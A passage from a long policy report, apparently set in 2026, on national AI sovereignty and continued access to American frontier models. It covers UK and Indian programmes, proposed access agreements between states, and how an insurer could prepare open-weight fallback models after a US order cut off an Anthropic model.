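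Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 130 to 180 megawatts, 26 to 36 times as much, and the largest American sites are far bigger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, roughly 190 times the power of Isambard-AI.

The United Kingdom's next large national AI supercomputer is due in 2030. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI* allocates £750 million to it within a £1.1 billion hardware plan. Blackman (2026), in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, places it in Edinburgh, but Verdict's *UK government launches $1.5bn strategy to boost AI hardware* lists the Edinburgh supercomputer as a separate £750 million project.

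The hardware plan is also meant to reduce dependence on American chips. The government has promised to spend £150 million on new kinds of chips before they are proven at scale. In November its Sovereign AI fund invested in Fractile, a British chip designer, as part of a funding round worth more than £500 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. The fund normally invests £1 million to £10 million in a company, according to its website. If it kept to that range, it supplied at most 2% of the round, so the government has a small stake in Fractile and probably little say over it.

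The fund launched in April 2026 with £500 million, and HM Treasury added £60 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). On 2 December the government awarded the first two contracts from a separate £180 million programme, under which public bodies become early customers of British AI companies. The contracts went to Arondite, which will help the armed forces run AI on the front line, and Doubleword, which aims to make the government's computing cheaper (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*).

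Britain is also getting a national model, Lumen Sovereign, from the start-up Cosine. BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large organisations are helping to decide what it should do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as an open-weight model, but in *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) Cosine promises only that customers will be able to run it on their own machines, with no outside connection. A customer with its own copy would be safe from a cut-off either way, but if Cosine keeps the weights private, everyone else will depend on Cosine's terms.

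Cosine has a budget of 500,000 hours on Nvidia GH200 chips. Each GH200 includes a processor about as fast as an H100, so if the chips average 40% of their peak speed, the training will take about:

500,000 × 3,600 seconds × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations

This is about 1/140 of the 10^26 operations at which the American AI Diffusion Rule would have started controlling models. Colossus 2 could supply the same number of chip-hours in 55 minutes.

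Cosine plans to take an existing mixture-of-experts design, "upcycle" it to a larger size and continue the training. This is a sensible use of 500,000 chip-hours, and it makes that small budget less hopeless than it looks. Upcycling normally starts from weights that somebody has already trained, but Cosine's announcement does not say whose. If they are foreign, "fully sovereign" would describe where the later training happened and who controls the result, but not where all of the model's ability came from. In that case, Britain would not have shown that it could produce such a model without foreign help.

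Cosine was aiming to have its model ready in late 2026. In late October, techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* described the model as in development, so nobody outside the company could yet compare it with the open-weight models that British companies can already download.

The October package shows how hard it is to avoid American models. In it, AI minister Kanishka Narayan says that Britain cannot "rely entirely on technology built overseas". It also includes a £100 million laboratory for detecting biological threats, which will use up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Another order like June's could therefore interrupt some of Britain's biosecurity work. Narayan's statement does allow for some reliance on foreign technology, and a laboratory that refused the strongest models to avoid this risk would probably do worse research.

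### India: models for use rather than parity

India had 11 sovereign AI projects by mid-2026, more than any other country in the CNAS index. CNAS also counts India among the few places with working programmes for computing power, models and data. Other examples are South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan.

India's best-known models come from Sarvam, a company that trains them on Indian languages with government support. According to Sacra, one has 105 billion weights, less than a twenty-fifth as many as Kimi K3. That gap matters less for much of what India wants. Sarvam's models are used in health and education, where a model that understands a patient's question in her own language may be more useful than a more capable one that does not. The government judges the programme by how widely people use it.

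Mint, an Indian business newspaper, argued for this approach in an editorial after the June order. It called the cost of pursuing the frontier prohibitive and proposed "strategic autonomy" instead, meaning that no decision taken abroad should be able to disable AI in healthcare, education, government or defence. It thought open models could already handle ordinary business tasks, but start-ups that rely on the strongest foreign models were more exposed. It also saw an opportunity for India's large IT services companies to sell foreign customers systems that work with any model.

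India is still some way from meeting Mint's standard. Sacra reports that government platforms still run on Amazon's cloud. If the US government ordered Amazon to stop serving them, India would keep its models but would have to find somewhere else to run them. One of its new supercomputers uses American chips and Emirati funding, so India also needs good relations with both governments to build a successor. Even so, the Indian programme has cost far less than the Emirati one, and it has produced models that do something American companies were slow to offer.

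### How many national projects have foreign partners

When CNAS first published its Sovereign AI Index in April 2026, about 70% of infrastructure and model projects had at least one disclosed foreign partner. By the August update, this had fallen to about 63%. According to CNAS, four-fifths of the projects with a disclosed foreign partner involved an American company, or about half of all the infrastructure and model projects it tracks.

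The fall may mean that countries are becoming more independent, because roughly half of the projects added since January have no disclosed foreign partner. It may also mean that countries have announced less about their suppliers, because newer projects have had less time to sign contracts and publish details. A project without a disclosed partner can still buy Nvidia chips from a local dealer. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

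Disclosed investment is much more concentrated than the projects are. Ten countries account for roughly 90% of it, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, which would pay for about one frontier training run in 2026 but not for any of the chips needed to repeat it. Forty percent of the countries in the index have only one project.

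Governments rarely built on Chinese models before 2025, but projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan, now do. American models still make up three-fifths of the foreign models that governments have disclosed building on.

### The case for building at home

George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, argues that a country should not depend solely on systems it cannot verify and that others can switch off. He does not expect Britain to match the spending of the largest AI companies. According to UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*, which relays an interview with the Guardian, he wants intellectual property that the country owns and smaller models for British start-ups.

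A national model can give a government bargaining power, because a threat to withdraw the American one does less damage if the country has an alternative. So can expertise that the producer state wants, though Britain's experience suggests that the leverage from expertise is limited. The AI Security Institute tests models for the leading American developers, yet in September it wrote that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* connects this with reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan attributed this to conversations with the US government but warned that anyone who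 relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Woodward and Rogoyski offer satellite navigation as a precedent. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia and China also built or revived their own, and together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. The precedent supports the claim that allies will pay a lot to avoid depending on a promise. It is less encouraging for AI, because Europe would have to catch up with OpenAI every few months, whereas it had to catch up with GPS more or less once, since a navigation satellite can do the same job for many years.

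The strongest practical argument is for a guaranteed minimum service, because sorting security alerts, deciding which software to patch first and reviewing ordinary code do not need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build domestic capacity to run open-weight models for government and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost single-digit millions, and a team to test and operate these systems would cost tens of millions a year.

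The smallest useful purchase might be about 64 chips, the minimum Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. At $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, including its share of the data centre, they would cost about $2 million to $3 million. This installation could not serve a whole civil service, but it could keep a few essential systems running while officials negotiated with Washington.

The team that builds a national model may be more valuable than the model itself. A government needs people who can check a developer's claims about a foreign model and run a downloaded copy, and training even a mediocre national model teaches some of these skills. Chatham House adds that a domestic industry gives a country companies that can use foreign technology, even if they never compete with OpenAI.

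### The case against

The main objection is cost. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $3.7 billion in public AI contracts across Europe between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, about 77 times as much. Public contracts and private investment are different kinds of spending, and European public spending is rising, but no plausible error in either figure would close the gap.

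Woodward and Rogoyski, who want governments to buy a minimum service, think a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure "almost certainly" protects more today than a pound spent on training a model. Most successful attacks still exploit unpatched systems and weak passwords. The Tony Blair Institute, which they cite, thinks countries will fall behind mainly because they fail to use existing AI.

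A survey in the Mozilla report gives this some support. Tech.eu reports that 79% of the developers surveyed use open models, but only 51% of those users get them into production, against 63% for closed models. Mozilla mostly blames the surrounding tools and a lack of trust rather than the models' ability. If Mozilla is right, a government could do more for its companies by paying for better tools, security checks and technical support than by paying for another model. In *Rethinking AI Sovereignty*, the World Economic Forum makes the related complaint that governments have confused sovereignty with owning data centres.

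Critics, including CNAS, also object that building at home only shifts the dependence to chips. Quartz points out that Nvidia has roughly 90% of the AI chip market, that its only serious rival, AMD, is also American, and that two other American companies, Dell and Supermicro, supply most of the servers.

Dependence on chips is much less urgent than dependence on a running service. If Washington blocked chip sales to France, the chips already there would gradually wear out and fall behind newer ones, but France would have years to respond, compared with the few hours that Anthropic's customers had in June.

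That advantage comes from having some chips and a copy of a good model, which a country can get for millions of dollars. Spending billions on training adds much less protection against a cut-off, because the larger cluster also needs American replacement chips and the model it produces is soon out of date. The extra spending is easier to justify for a country like the UAE, which expects to sell computing power, or for a group of countries sharing the cost, than for a country that mainly wants to keep its hospitals and banks running.

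## Agreements between states on continued access

A country that cannot afford to build its own frontier model can seek a promise of continued access to a foreign one. As of early December 2026, no treaty gives any country the right to keep using a foreign AI model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, access depends mainly on two states' export bureaucracies, companies' terms of service and improvised bargains between governments. Some of those bargains are valuable, but the producer state can end any of them.

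### The Emirati bargain

The "acceleration partnership" between the United States and the United Arab Emirates is the closest thing to an access agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski treat it as an example of a wider bargain, in which a dependent state accepts conditions in return for continued supply. These conditions may include security commitments, a preference for American suppliers and limits on cooperation with Chinese technology companies. Saudi Arabia has followed the same pattern with HUMAIN, a state-backed company that plans 2,200 megawatts of data centres.

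The Emirati agreement mostly concerns chips and data centres. It did not protect access to models in June, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter required a licence for every destination. A ministry in Abu Dhabi that used Fable 5 would have lost it at the same moment as the Paris bank. Although the UAE had limited its dealings with China, it had no better claim to continued access to American models than a country that had promised nothing. It did have plenty of American hardware for running a downloaded model in the meantime.

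### American AI in packages

The Commerce Department also runs the American SI Exports Program to sell American AI abroad. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. On 16 November the department selected 33 consortia, led by 19 companies, several of which lead more than one. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that the department had received 78 applications. Each consortium offers a complete package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications, which American officials will market to foreign governments. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with a particular foreign deal in mind and supply only the parts it needs.

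IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the selected groups get priority in export licensing, introductions to federal lenders, and help from American officials in reaching buyers. These benefits all go to the seller. A foreign buyer may get its chips sooner, but nobody promises that the models will keep running. Terms can also change quickly. On the day the department announced the 33 groups, BIS issued the rule requiring chip licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

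In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. Their article came out on 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter. Promising continued service would be a good use of the programme, because no company can make that promise on the government's behalf. Woodward and Rogoyski want buyers to insist that these packages include enforceable continuity guarantees and rights to buy a fallback.

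Buyers have some leverage because the programme is partly meant to win customers from Chinese suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI ‘national champions’* describes Huawei's expansion in Europe and Latin America as one of the concerns behind the programme. A government with a Chinese offer could ask for a notice period as a condition of buying through the programme instead.

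PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes a separate State Department programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies. The programme may help a French data centre get its equipment, but faster trade in goods would not secure access to a model that runs on servers in Virginia, because using it remotely involves no customs clearance.

### Restricted models for allied governments

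Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to new American models under an informal arrangement. It lost that access after a White House request to developers and regained it by October (see section 7). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation for withholding its latest Mythos model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for access to be restored and partly credited a summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives.

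The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as the withdrawal of a request to developers. American companies may share their models with the institute again, but Britain has no right to them, and the administration could repeat its request at any time. The arrangement also covers only testing, so it does not allow British hospitals, for example, to use the models. Most dependent states have neither a testing institute that American companies value nor a monarch who could host a summit.

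NATO gets its access from a company, OpenAI, which announced in November that it was supplying advanced cybersecurity models to the alliance's core institutions through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders. According to Yeni Safak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. In their test of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to break into a simulated corporate network, so 300 billion tokens would cover about 3,000 attempts at that limit. OpenAI also works with the EU's cybersecurity agency and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

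These agencies have tools that ordinary customers cannot get. But if Lutnick sent OpenAI the letter he sent Anthropic, the company would need a licence to keep serving the agencies, regardless of their contracts.

American agencies have easier access than foreign ones. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that verified security teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud built for American government work. A French agency would have to apply through Anthropic's general programme for security teams, and American officials would help review its application if it wanted the top tier.

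Proposals for firmer arrangements have made little progress. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* cites unnamed sources who said that the leaders discussed "trusted partner" access to American models in June, but they have not announced an agreement. In November Representative Lori Trahan, who is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, said that the United States should give priority to its Five Eyes intelligence partners, particularly Australia and Britain. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that she also told an Australian newspaper it had been wrong to withhold Mythos from them. Her position may matter because her party will soon control Congress. Giving the Five Eyes priority would not help the Paris bank, because France is not a member.

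### What Washington and Beijing discuss

The United States and China, the two producer states, have begun to discuss AI, but not who may use their models. In September they announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

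US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin unless a human takes part in the decision. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent thought this would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

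The dialogue could affect customers in third countries, even though none of these subjects concerns them. If the two governments settle on similar tests for dangerous models, each might use the results to justify withholding a model from the rest of the world.

### A guarantee on paper

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states seek standing assurances like those countries use to secure supplies of energy and defence equipment. The assurances would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. They also recommend notice and transition terms in contracts, and priority for the defenders of critical infrastructure.

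Older export-control agreements offer little to copy in an agreement on continued access. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM to coordinate which technologies they would keep from the Soviet bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded it in 1996, covers goods with both civil and military uses. In both, governments agreed on what to withhold from others but did not commit to selling to one another.

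Anyone drafting an access agreement would therefore have to start almost from scratch. The table gives possible wording for a hypothetical agreement between the United States and the European Union.

| Clause | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | A government may restrict a model only if it gives attackers a listed ability that no unrestricted model gives them, and must state what would end the restriction |
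| Advance consultation | 72 hours' notice to the other side, or a meeting within 24 hours of an emergency order |
| Exemption for allies | Organisations registered in the EU keep their access if their own government vouches for them |
| Exemption for defenders | Listed infrastructure operators and security agencies keep their access even if others lose it |
| Transition period | Existing customers keep the service for 30 days |
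| Remedies | An immediate right to a substitute model, and arbitration if the restriction lasts more than 60 days |

### Criteria and consultation on 12 June

Under the first clause, Lutnick would have had trouble using Amazon's jailbreak to justify restricting Fable 5, because Anthropic reported that several unrestricted models, including one from China, could produce the same results. He would have had a stronger case for restricting Mythos 5, which had far fewer safeguards and much greater hacking ability. Ordinary customers would probably have kept access to Fable while the government argued with Anthropic about Mythos.

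The requirement to state what would end the restriction might have mattered more, because officials gave conflicting answers to that question in June. If the conditions had been in writing, Anthropic could at least have started work on the right one that weekend.

But the administration has since kept its framework for reviewing models private. A coalition from the left and the right has asked it to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that membership of the "trusted partner" programme is among the most sought-after in corporate America, although hardly anyone knows how the programme works. The administration is unlikely to disclose its criteria to France if it will not show them to American companies.

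The consultation clause, which required 72 hours' notice, would have delayed the order until late on Monday 15 June at the earliest, the first day of the G7 summit in Evian. Without it, Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 11:21 pm Paris time on Friday, and Fable stopped responding just before 4 am. With the delay, Macron and the other leaders would have been discussing a proposed order with Trump instead of complaining about one he had already imposed. Britain's AI Security Institute could also have spent the weekend testing the jailbreak and given both sides a second opinion.

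The objection to advance notice is that it can leak. If news of an unpatched jailbreak got out, attackers would have three days to use it. The wording therefore allows an emergency order first and a meeting afterwards. Lutnick would almost certainly have called his order an emergency, so the customers would still have lost Fable that night. But their governments would have had a formal say from Saturday, which could have shortened the 18 days.

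### Exemptions that a provider can apply

An exemption for allies based on nationality would have failed on 12 June because Anthropic could not tell French users from Brazilian ones. The exemption has to depend on something a provider can look up within a few hours, such as a company's registration number.

Lutnick's second letter shows that a government can grant access to a list of organisations rather than to individuals. He restored Mythos 5 on that basis on 26 June, so Anthropic did not have to check users' nationalities. He described the recipients as "trusted", but Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reports that they were all American. A similar list of European organisations would have required only permission and no new technology.

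In return for continued access, European governments could vouch for their own companies. One plausible reason for the worldwide ban was that Chinese intelligence might use a shell company in a country such as France to gain access. French officials are better placed than Anthropic to find out who owns a French company, and under the illustrative wording they would have to vouch for it. The 2025 Diffusion Rule similarly let governments double their national chip cap by promising to protect the chips. However, France would have an incentive to vouch too generously for its own companies, so Washington would probably demand the right to remove companies from the list.

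The exemption for defenders would have been the easiest to apply. Anthropic had already chosen the foreign members of Project Glasswing, so those with access to Mythos 5 could have kept it on 12 June without anyone drawing up a new list. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that producer states encourage such arrangements for security agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries.

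The clause would have helped few users, and the Paris bank was not one of them. But covering so few users also gives it the best chance of acceptance. The United States would be trusting perhaps a few hundred organisations that it could name, and an attack on a European power grid or payment network could easily hurt American companies too.

### Transition and remedies

With a 30-day transition period, existing customers would not have lost Fable, because the period would have run until 12 July and Anthropic restored the model on 1 July. Legion, the legal-software company that sued the government, would have had no reason to sue.

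This clause is the hardest for the government to accept. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, a transition period would have left attackers with access to it for a month. The case for waiting was also weak in June, because the model was three days old and hardly anyone depended on it. A better clause might set a longer transition for a model that has been on sale for a year than for one released a few days earlier.

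The parties could also allow only harmless uses during the transition. Anthropic was already sending Fable's blocked security questions to the older Opus 4.8. It could have sent every security question there for a few weeks and let customers keep using Fable for contracts and loan files. Someone might still have gotten past the filter, but officials would have had an option other than doing nothing or cutting off all access.

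Unlike an agreement between states, a notice term in an ordinary contract would protect the Paris bank only against withdrawals that Anthropic itself decides on. Anthropic could promise 30 days' notice, but it could not keep that promise if doing so were a crime.

Remedies would have helped least. If the contract had refunded the fee for each day without service, the bank would have got back 60% of a month's bill for the 18 days, which would not have made up for the loss if the model was doing important work. Arbitration would have been too slow, since the panel would probably not have chosen its chairman before Fable was back.

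An immediate right to a substitute is more useful in a short cut-off. In June, customers had a substitute in practice because Lutnick did not restrict Opus 4.8. They would not have to rely on such luck again if Washington guaranteed never to restrict the newest model and its predecessor at the same time. This guarantee would constrain the United States little, since it could still withdraw the most dangerous system.

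### Why a signed promise might not hold

No American government would sign such an agreement without an exception for national security, and the June order was a national security order. A government can interpret such an exception broadly. The GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a member take certain actions that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. The United States relied on this exception to defend its 2018 tariffs on foreign steel, including steel from allies. World Trade Organization panels rejected the defence in 2022, but the United States said it would keep the tariffs anyway.

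Drafters could narrow the exception by having each emergency order lapse after 14 days unless the government renewed it with reasons. In June the 14 days would have ended on the 26th, when Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to his American list but left Fable switched off. He would have had to give reasons that day for keeping Fable off.

Agreements could also bar governments from treating foreign customers worse than their own citizens. In an editorial in The Straits Times, The Economist suspects that the administration wanted to shut off Fable for everyone and targeted foreigners only as a way to do that. If so, an equal-treatment rule would have changed nothing in June. The rule would matter more once providers can check passports, because officials will hesitate longer over an order that also cuts off American companies.

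A second problem is that the American government does not own the models. Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes a promise about AI even less credible than one about satellite navigation, since a private company also has duties to its shareholders and creditors. The company can retire a model, raise the price or go bankrupt without breaking any agreement between states.

A company that wants to keep serving foreigners also can't simply do so. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An effective guarantee would have to change American law so that an order that breached it was invalid and a company could ignore the order without risking prosecution. Companies can barely challenge such orders in court now.

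A later government can withdraw from an agreement. In January 2025 the US Diffusion Rule put France on a list of 18 favoured countries, and four months later a new administration announced that it was dropping the rule. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would be harder to abandon, but presidents have withdrawn from such treaties without asking the Senate again.

Galileo, the European alternative to GPS described in section 7, suggests that allies build their own systems when a promise of access may not last. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the mere possibility of being denied GPS was enough to get Galileo built. If a guarantee of access to AI were weak, European governments would probably sign it and keep paying for alternatives.

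### What dependent states can bargain with

The simplest reply to these doubts is that the United States needs foreign customers, but that did not stop Lutnick on 12 June, when the companies had just as much foreign revenue at stake. Most of Anthropic's consumer use is overseas, and The Economist notes that Europe's payments to America for intellectual property have risen fivefold in a decade. The risk to foreign revenue may help to explain why the shutdown lasted only 18 days, though nobody in the administration has said so.

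A country can also gain some power over access by hosting part of the industry. According to HeadTopics, Anthropic is considering Australia, among other places, for its first data centre outside the United States for training models. If it builds there, Australian officials would have some power over a site the company needs. The United States would still have more, however. In her Atlantic Council article, Abdillahi points out that American export law generally applies to the company and its technology wherever the servers are.

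Other countries control things that the American AI industry cannot do without, such as Dutch lithography machines and the Taiwanese factories that make its chips, but withholding them would take effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, those already in use would keep printing chips for as long as they had spare parts. American developers might notice in a year or two, whereas Anthropic's customers noticed in an evening. The Netherlands would also lose one of its most valuable exports, partly for the benefit of companies in other countries, such as banks in Paris.

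China can apply pressure faster by restricting mineral exports, but doing so is risky. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban as part of a trade truce. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the suspension was due to end in late November, and Beijing threatened countermeasures after the BIS rule of 16 November. The threat of losing these minerals had not prevented the rule. An economist quoted in the article said Beijing needed to hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would wreck the truce. If restricting critical exports is that risky for China, it would probably be even riskier for the Netherlands.

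Abdillahi argues that African governments should negotiate collectively because each is in a weak position when it deals with Washington alone. She points to the encryption controls of the 1990s, when the EU negotiated as a bloc and won looser rules for its members first, while African states got what remained. She considers collective negotiation urgent because building AI capacity across the continent could take five to ten years, and Washington is deciding on access now.

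She concedes that blocs are slow. The African Union could hardly have agreed on a position in the 18 days that Fable was off, so it would need to agree on one before the next order. Countries are also tempted to defect. Once Britain has its testing access and the UAE has its chips, neither has much reason to risk them for a common front, and Washington can offer the next country a private deal too.

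Britain's own history suggests that building domestic capability might work better. The United States stopped helping the British nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War and resumed cooperation in the 1950s, after Britain had developed technology of its own. By then an American refusal no longer kept Britain from having the bomb, and British scientists had results worth exchanging.

A good open-weight model gives a country only part of what it needs to negotiate continued access. If France can download a model nearly as capable as one the United States withholds, withholding it achieves less, and American officials have less reason to insist on it. But France has not learned anything that the Americans would want in return, because Moonshot, a Chinese company, built the model.

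## Engineering: how a company can prepare to lose a model

A company can decide what its systems do when it loses access to a model, even though it cannot change export law or sign treaties. For example, a hypothetical insurer in Munich with 6,000 employees uses an American frontier model through an API. Its programmers use the model to write code, its claims department to read accident reports and draft decisions, and its security team to sort alerts.

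Woodward and Rogoyski advise such a company to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably under the jurisdiction of different producer states, and an open-weight model, ideally running in a domestic data centre. They note that existing continuity plans had missed this risk. Those plans prepare for a supplier that breaks down, but in June the supplier was working normally and the law forbade it to provide the service.

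### Finding every use of the model

The insurer knows about the uses it pays for directly, but it probably knows less about uses inside the software it buys, such as a fraud-detection product or a call-centre tool that passes text to the same model under the vendor's own contract. In June, GitHub's customers lost access to Fable 5 without ever having dealt with Anthropic.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, recommends tracing these indirect connections and checking model aliases, which are names such as "latest" that a supplier can point at a new model at any time. A program set to use "latest" could have started using Fable 5 on 9 June and lost it three days later, even though nobody at the insurer had chosen that model.

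An EU insurer can start this list from records it already keeps. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires it to have a register of its technology suppliers and an exit plan for those that support critical functions. The insurer can add to the register the exact model behind each product, where that model runs, and what would stop working without it. It can use its network logs to find programs that call a model from inside the company. Calls that a vendor makes from its own servers don't appear in those logs, so the insurer has to ask each vendor about them in writing.

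### Which tasks need the best model

Next, the insurer has to find out how much worse each job gets with a weaker model. Published benchmarks are a reasonable place to start. The scores below, out of 100, come from *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's page accompanying the model's weights. Fable 5 stands for the insurer's main model, Opus 4.8 for the same supplier's older one, and the other two for possible fallbacks.

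| Benchmark | Work it tests | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey Lab-AA | Legal tasks | 93.6 | 91.1 | 94.6 | 91.0 |
| CorpFin v2 | Corporate finance | 71.8 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 66.1 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Questions on documents supplied as page images | 69.9 | 63.9 | 63.3 | 41.4 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 70.0 | 59.0 | 67.5 | 46.2 |

All four models are within four points of each other on legal tasks, so the insurer could probably use any of them for contract review. GLM-5.2 is 28 points behind Fable 5 on page images, so a claims department that receives photographed garage bills would certainly notice a switch to GLM-5.2, though one that receives typed reports might barely notice.

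Moonshot AI has an interest in these comparisons. It ran the page-image test itself but took the legal and finance scores from outside evaluators, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. It also conceded at the launch that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

As section 7 explained, routine security work such as sorting alerts does not need a frontier model. K3's weak results on hacking tests suggest that searching for unknown vulnerabilities does. Some work can also wait. If the insurer planned to rewrite an old billing system this year, it can do so 18 days later.

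### Choosing a second supplier and a fallback

Another American supplier is the easiest backup, and it would have been enough in June, when the order named only Anthropic. It would not help if an order covered every American developer. The other country that produces these models is China, but using a Chinese company's API would mean sending customers' medical reports there, which the insurer's data-protection officer is unlikely to accept.

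A supplier outside both countries, such as Mistral in France, avoids these problems but may offer a weaker model. Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* quotes Octave Klaba, chief executive of the French cloud company OVHcloud, calling European open-source models "not impressive". A weaker model may still be good enough for claims letters.

The open-weight fallback can be a Chinese model, because a copy on the insurer's own machines doesn't have to send any data abroad. Orange, the French telecoms company, compared using a Chinese model this way to buying a painting in China and bringing it home.

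Any hosted replacement could run short of capacity, because everyone who lost the original model will want it at the same time. Moonshot ran short when it launched K3, and Mistral would probably face far greater demand after an order covering all American models. The insurer therefore needs either a contract that reserves capacity or its own chips.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights locally, since a download site can close as easily as an API. They cite reports from July that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, lobbied against such restrictions, and Americans could still download new Chinese weights in November. K3 takes about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit line, and the file may not be there later, so the insurer should download it now. It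 should also keep copies of the licence and the software that runs the model.

### How many chips the fallback needs

Section 1 used one byte per weight as a rough guide. Moonshot actually stores most of K3's weights at 4 bits, or half a byte:

2.8 × 10^12 weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the American chip maker AMD (2026). The 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each group of weights, and Moonshot keeps about 2% of the weights at 16 bits.

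The chips need working memory too, mainly for a record of the conversation so far. In K3, this record takes 576 numbers per token in each of 24 layers. At one byte per number, a conversation of the maximum length needs:

1,048,576 tokens × 576 × 24 ≈ 14.5 gigabytes on every chip

A claims file of 50,000 tokens would need only about 0.7 gigabytes.

AMD loaded K3 on one server with eight of its MI355X chips. The weights took up about 205 of each chip's 309 gigabytes, which leaves room for perhaps a hundred such claims files at once, not counting other overheads. AMD ran 1,319 school maths problems to check that the model worked, but did not publish how fast it ran.

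Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips. Hyperstack, a cloud company, says this is because K3 runs more efficiently when fast links join many chips. The recommendation is therefore meant for a busy service, and a company that needs K3 only in an emergency can manage with fewer.

How many fewer depends on traffic. Suppose the insurer processes 400 million tokens on a working day, nearly all within eight hours, and that its busiest moments are twice the average. (These figures are invented.) LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running models, reached 2,633 tokens per second per chip with K3 after a good deal of tuning. At that speed:

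400,000,000 ÷ 28,800 seconds × 2 ≈ 27,800 tokens per second

27,800 ÷ 2,633 ≈ 11 chips

Two servers of eight chips each would therefore be more than enough. But the insurer's engineers are unlikely to match LMSYS's speed on their first evening, and at a third of that speed they would need 32 chips. They could also reduce traffic by pausing the coding agents, which tend to use many tokens, while keeping the claims department running.

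At the $30,000 to $50,000 a chip used in section 7, 16 chips would cost $480,000 to $800,000.

Many tasks don't need K3. A model with 30 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at similar precision, roughly 1% of K3's size, and fits on a single chip. It may be good enough to sort the post by type of claim, find policy numbers or translate a letter, especially if the insurer adapts it to the job, as the Swiss canton of Ticino did. A small model is a poor choice when the task has many steps or when the insurer cannot easily check the answer.

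### A routing layer between the applications and the models

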